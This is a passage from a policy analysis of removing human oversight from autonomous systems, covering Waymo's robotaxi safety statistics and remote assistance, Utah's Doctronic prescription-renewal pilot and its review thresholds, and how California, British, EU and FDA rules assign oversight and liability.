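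In reply, Waymo cites the outside audit of its remote assistance, which doesn't address how much the agents contribute to safety. Waymo could measure their contribution by recording what each car planned to do before an agent answered, then simulating that plan. If the plan would have been safe in nearly every case involving toppled cones, for example, Waymo could stop sending agents those requests while still sending them requests about school buses.

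Crash counts also miss delays to ambulances and violations that don't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi, but excludes those in which nothing touches its car, even if the car may have contributed. It excludes them because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. The rule treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, but it could favour a fleet whose typical failure is stopping in the road while other drivers swerve around it.

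Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. By June it was slightly short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, and its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Waymo was plainly not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

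As interim evidence, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but the simulation can't reveal deaths that the software might cause in ways human drivers don't.

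The record also combines many software releases, and the next release may be worse. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which would take less than four weeks at 4 million miles a week. Showing that it was as good as Waymo's existing record would take about 270 million such miles, or more than a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release several times by then.

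### Disengagement reports

California has long published another measure of autonomy, the disengagement report. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies must report each time a safety driver takes control during testing because of a technical failure or another concern. These reports can't measure dependence on remote staff, because a remote agent's answer doesn't count as a disengagement. A company whose cars stopped for advice every 200 miles could still report no disengagements. The requirement also doesn't apply to service under a deployment permit, which covers Waymo's ordinary passenger rides.

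Disengagement numbers are a poor way to compare companies even in testing, and the DMV warns against using them for that. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over early can report more disengagements than one with worse software and drivers who wait longer to take over.

In February 2026, the DMV proposed replacing these reports with counts of system failures, immobilised vehicles, traffic violations and hard braking. Hard braking would mean slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more. These measures should reveal more about safety, including some near misses that crash counts leave out. But a car that gets an answer from a remote operator within seconds and drives on may not count as immobilised, so the new counts could still miss frequent help. The state utility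 regulator's count of stops for remote assistance comes closer to measuring how often cars get help.

### The first 250 patients in Utah

Utah's agreement lets Doctronic stop advance review by doctors after the first 250 patients. Suppose the doctors find no serious errors in that group. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. In a service that handled 100,000 patients a year, that would be 1,200 serious errors. If there were also none in the next 1,000 patients, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 240 a year.

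The limit depends on what the 250 refers to, and published accounts differ. In the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, it refers to patients, with one total for all drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico report from January, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which matches the stricter rule the state now applies.

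The stricter rule is a real improvement. If the state uses the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors would review 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per class, before the software worked alone in all of them. But a clean record in one class could still mean a serious error rate as high as 1.2%, and the limit is higher for individual drugs. The class for preventing blood clots contains five drugs, including aspirin and apixaban. If only 25 of its 250 prescriptions were for apixaban, a clean record could still mean a serious error rate as high as about 11% for that drug.

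Counting prescriptions also overstates the number of independent tests. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A hospital stay that one patient forgets to mention can therefore affect several of that patient's prescriptions. If 100 patients account for 250 prescriptions, the limit on the share of patients with a serious error would be 3%.

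For the second phase, the agreement requires a review of every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. If doctors checked 100 patients instead of 1,000 and found no errors, the results of that phase alone would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, instead of 0.3%.

Nolla Health's acne pilot ends advance review sooner, after 100 patients, according to HealthDay. That leaves a limit of 3%, which is easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners. Two newer Utah pilots, from August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is better than relying on a count alone, because officials can consider what the errors were and whether the cases included enough difficult patients.

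These calculations all assume that the reviewing doctors would recognise every serious error, and they don't compare the software with current practice. A patient whose prescription runs out may stop taking the drug, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Patients might be better off with software that prevented enough of those gaps, even if it made some errors that a doctor would have avoided.

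The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each of these agreements "a controlled test", but the published results have no comparison group. About three months into the pilot, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. A trial could randomly assign patients to the software or to ordinary renewal, then count hospital admissions and days without medication in each group.

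### Rules about the people who remain

Regulators differ on what people must still do once a system works without case-by-case approval.

| Law or regulator | What people must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and order cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes | Adopted April 2026, with some provisions phased in |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A licensed operator deals with problems on trips that have no responsible person in the car | Passed 2024; full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
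| EU AI Act | Overseers can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FDA | Depends on the device's approved use | Already in force |

California's rules are the most specific about emergencies. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave. Waits as long as those dispatchers had during the San Francisco power cut would breach the 30-second rule. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes new licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff, and notices that police can issue to a company when its car breaks a traffic law.

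The same rules require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to carry the public in light vehicles. Even if the driverless miles had no injury crashes, the true injury-crash rate could still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The mileage can show that a company is ready to be examined, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, which the rules also require. A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

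At the federal level, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance. He accepts that remote staff may be an important backup. An investigation could obtain the intervention rates that the companies refused to give him, though it would not itself set a standard.

The EU requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The system's designers must also help overseers resist automation bias. A program that issues normal X-ray reports could therefore comply if staff could monitor it effectively and stop it. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. For cars, the EU relies mainly on its separate vehicle-approval rules.

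The FDA has no general rule that a doctor must confirm an AI result. When it authorised LumineticsCore, it set conditions for that type of device, including clinical performance data and training for the staff who use it. The agency has so far stayed out of Utah's pilots, and *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Becker's quotes a former FDA chief counsel who thought the agency might defer to the state or eventually require authorisation, so a company can't assume this position is permanent.

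### Who answers for harm

Withdrawing the human also changes who is held responsible. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the supervisor but not Uber, and the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. When a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, an injured person would normally bring a claim against the company that runs it, or against the manufacturer if that is a different company. Waymo designs the software, owns the cars and employs or contracts the remote staff, so it can shift little of the responsibility to others. A driver using Tesla's supervised system in a private car generally remains responsible for watching the road.

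British law has settled more of this in advance. If a self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't first have to prove which part of the software was faulty. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The company behind an authorised vehicle answers to the regulator for how it drives, and a person who is in charge but not driving is immune from most offences that arise from the driving itself.

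The doctor who approves a medical decision usually bears responsibility for it, together with their employer. When autonomous software acts without that approval, responsibility has to be assigned another way. The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue the company and requires it to cover claims against the state agencies involved. According to Becker's, Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician.

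TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford law and health policy professor, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. Insurance can cover a claim, but it doesn't settle whether a court should judge the software like a doctor or like a defective product. The state later told the licensing board that the pilot's terms had been updated to clarify liability. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal unless a physician reviews it and is accountable for it at the time. This requirement would make responsibility clear, but it would also rule out the autonomous phases, however well the software performed.

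### Better on average, or safe in each situation

People who disagree about withdrawing the human often apply different standards. Some require the system to cause less harm than people do on average, while others require it to avoid unreasonable risk in every situation its maker could foresee.

The argument for judging an autonomous system by its average safety is that delaying its release can lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much better ones, and found that early release prevented more harm. Yet Waymo doesn't treat its own crash statistics as proof that its cars are safe enough. It uses a safety case to decide that before each release, and its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk.

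A fleet can pass the first standard and fail the second. Suppose it drives 200 million miles a year and has 2 serious-injury crashes in ordinary driving, where human drivers would have 42 over the same distance. A fault also makes it pass stopped school buses, seriously injuring 2 children a year, while human drivers would injure one every ten years. The fleet passes the first standard because its total of 4 is 90% below the human figure. It fails the second because a stopped school bus is foreseeable and the fleet is twenty times as dangerous as human drivers to the children getting off.

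Taking the whole fleet off the road would protect those children but lead to about 38 more serious crashes a year if human drivers replaced it. Leaving the fleet alone would put the children at risk to keep other people safer. A narrower restriction is better than either. The regulator could keep the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, or require a supervisor there, until the company corrects the fault. California did something similar in November when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.

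A hospital faces the same choice if a program finds more skin cancers than dermatologists do overall but fewer on dark skin. It could let the program work alone on patients for whom the evidence is good and keep a dermatologist for the others.

Britain's Act sets a target between the two standards. Its safety principles must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is more demanding than matching the average driver, because that average includes drunk drivers. But a company could meet that target overall while handling one kind of situation badly, so a regulator would need to examine common and dangerous situations separately.

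Examining situations one at a time covers only those that somebody has listed, and even a very good safety case will leave some out. For those, the decision whether to withdraw the human has to rest on the overall record, the upper limit on severe events, and whether the system can stop safely or reach a person when it meets something new.
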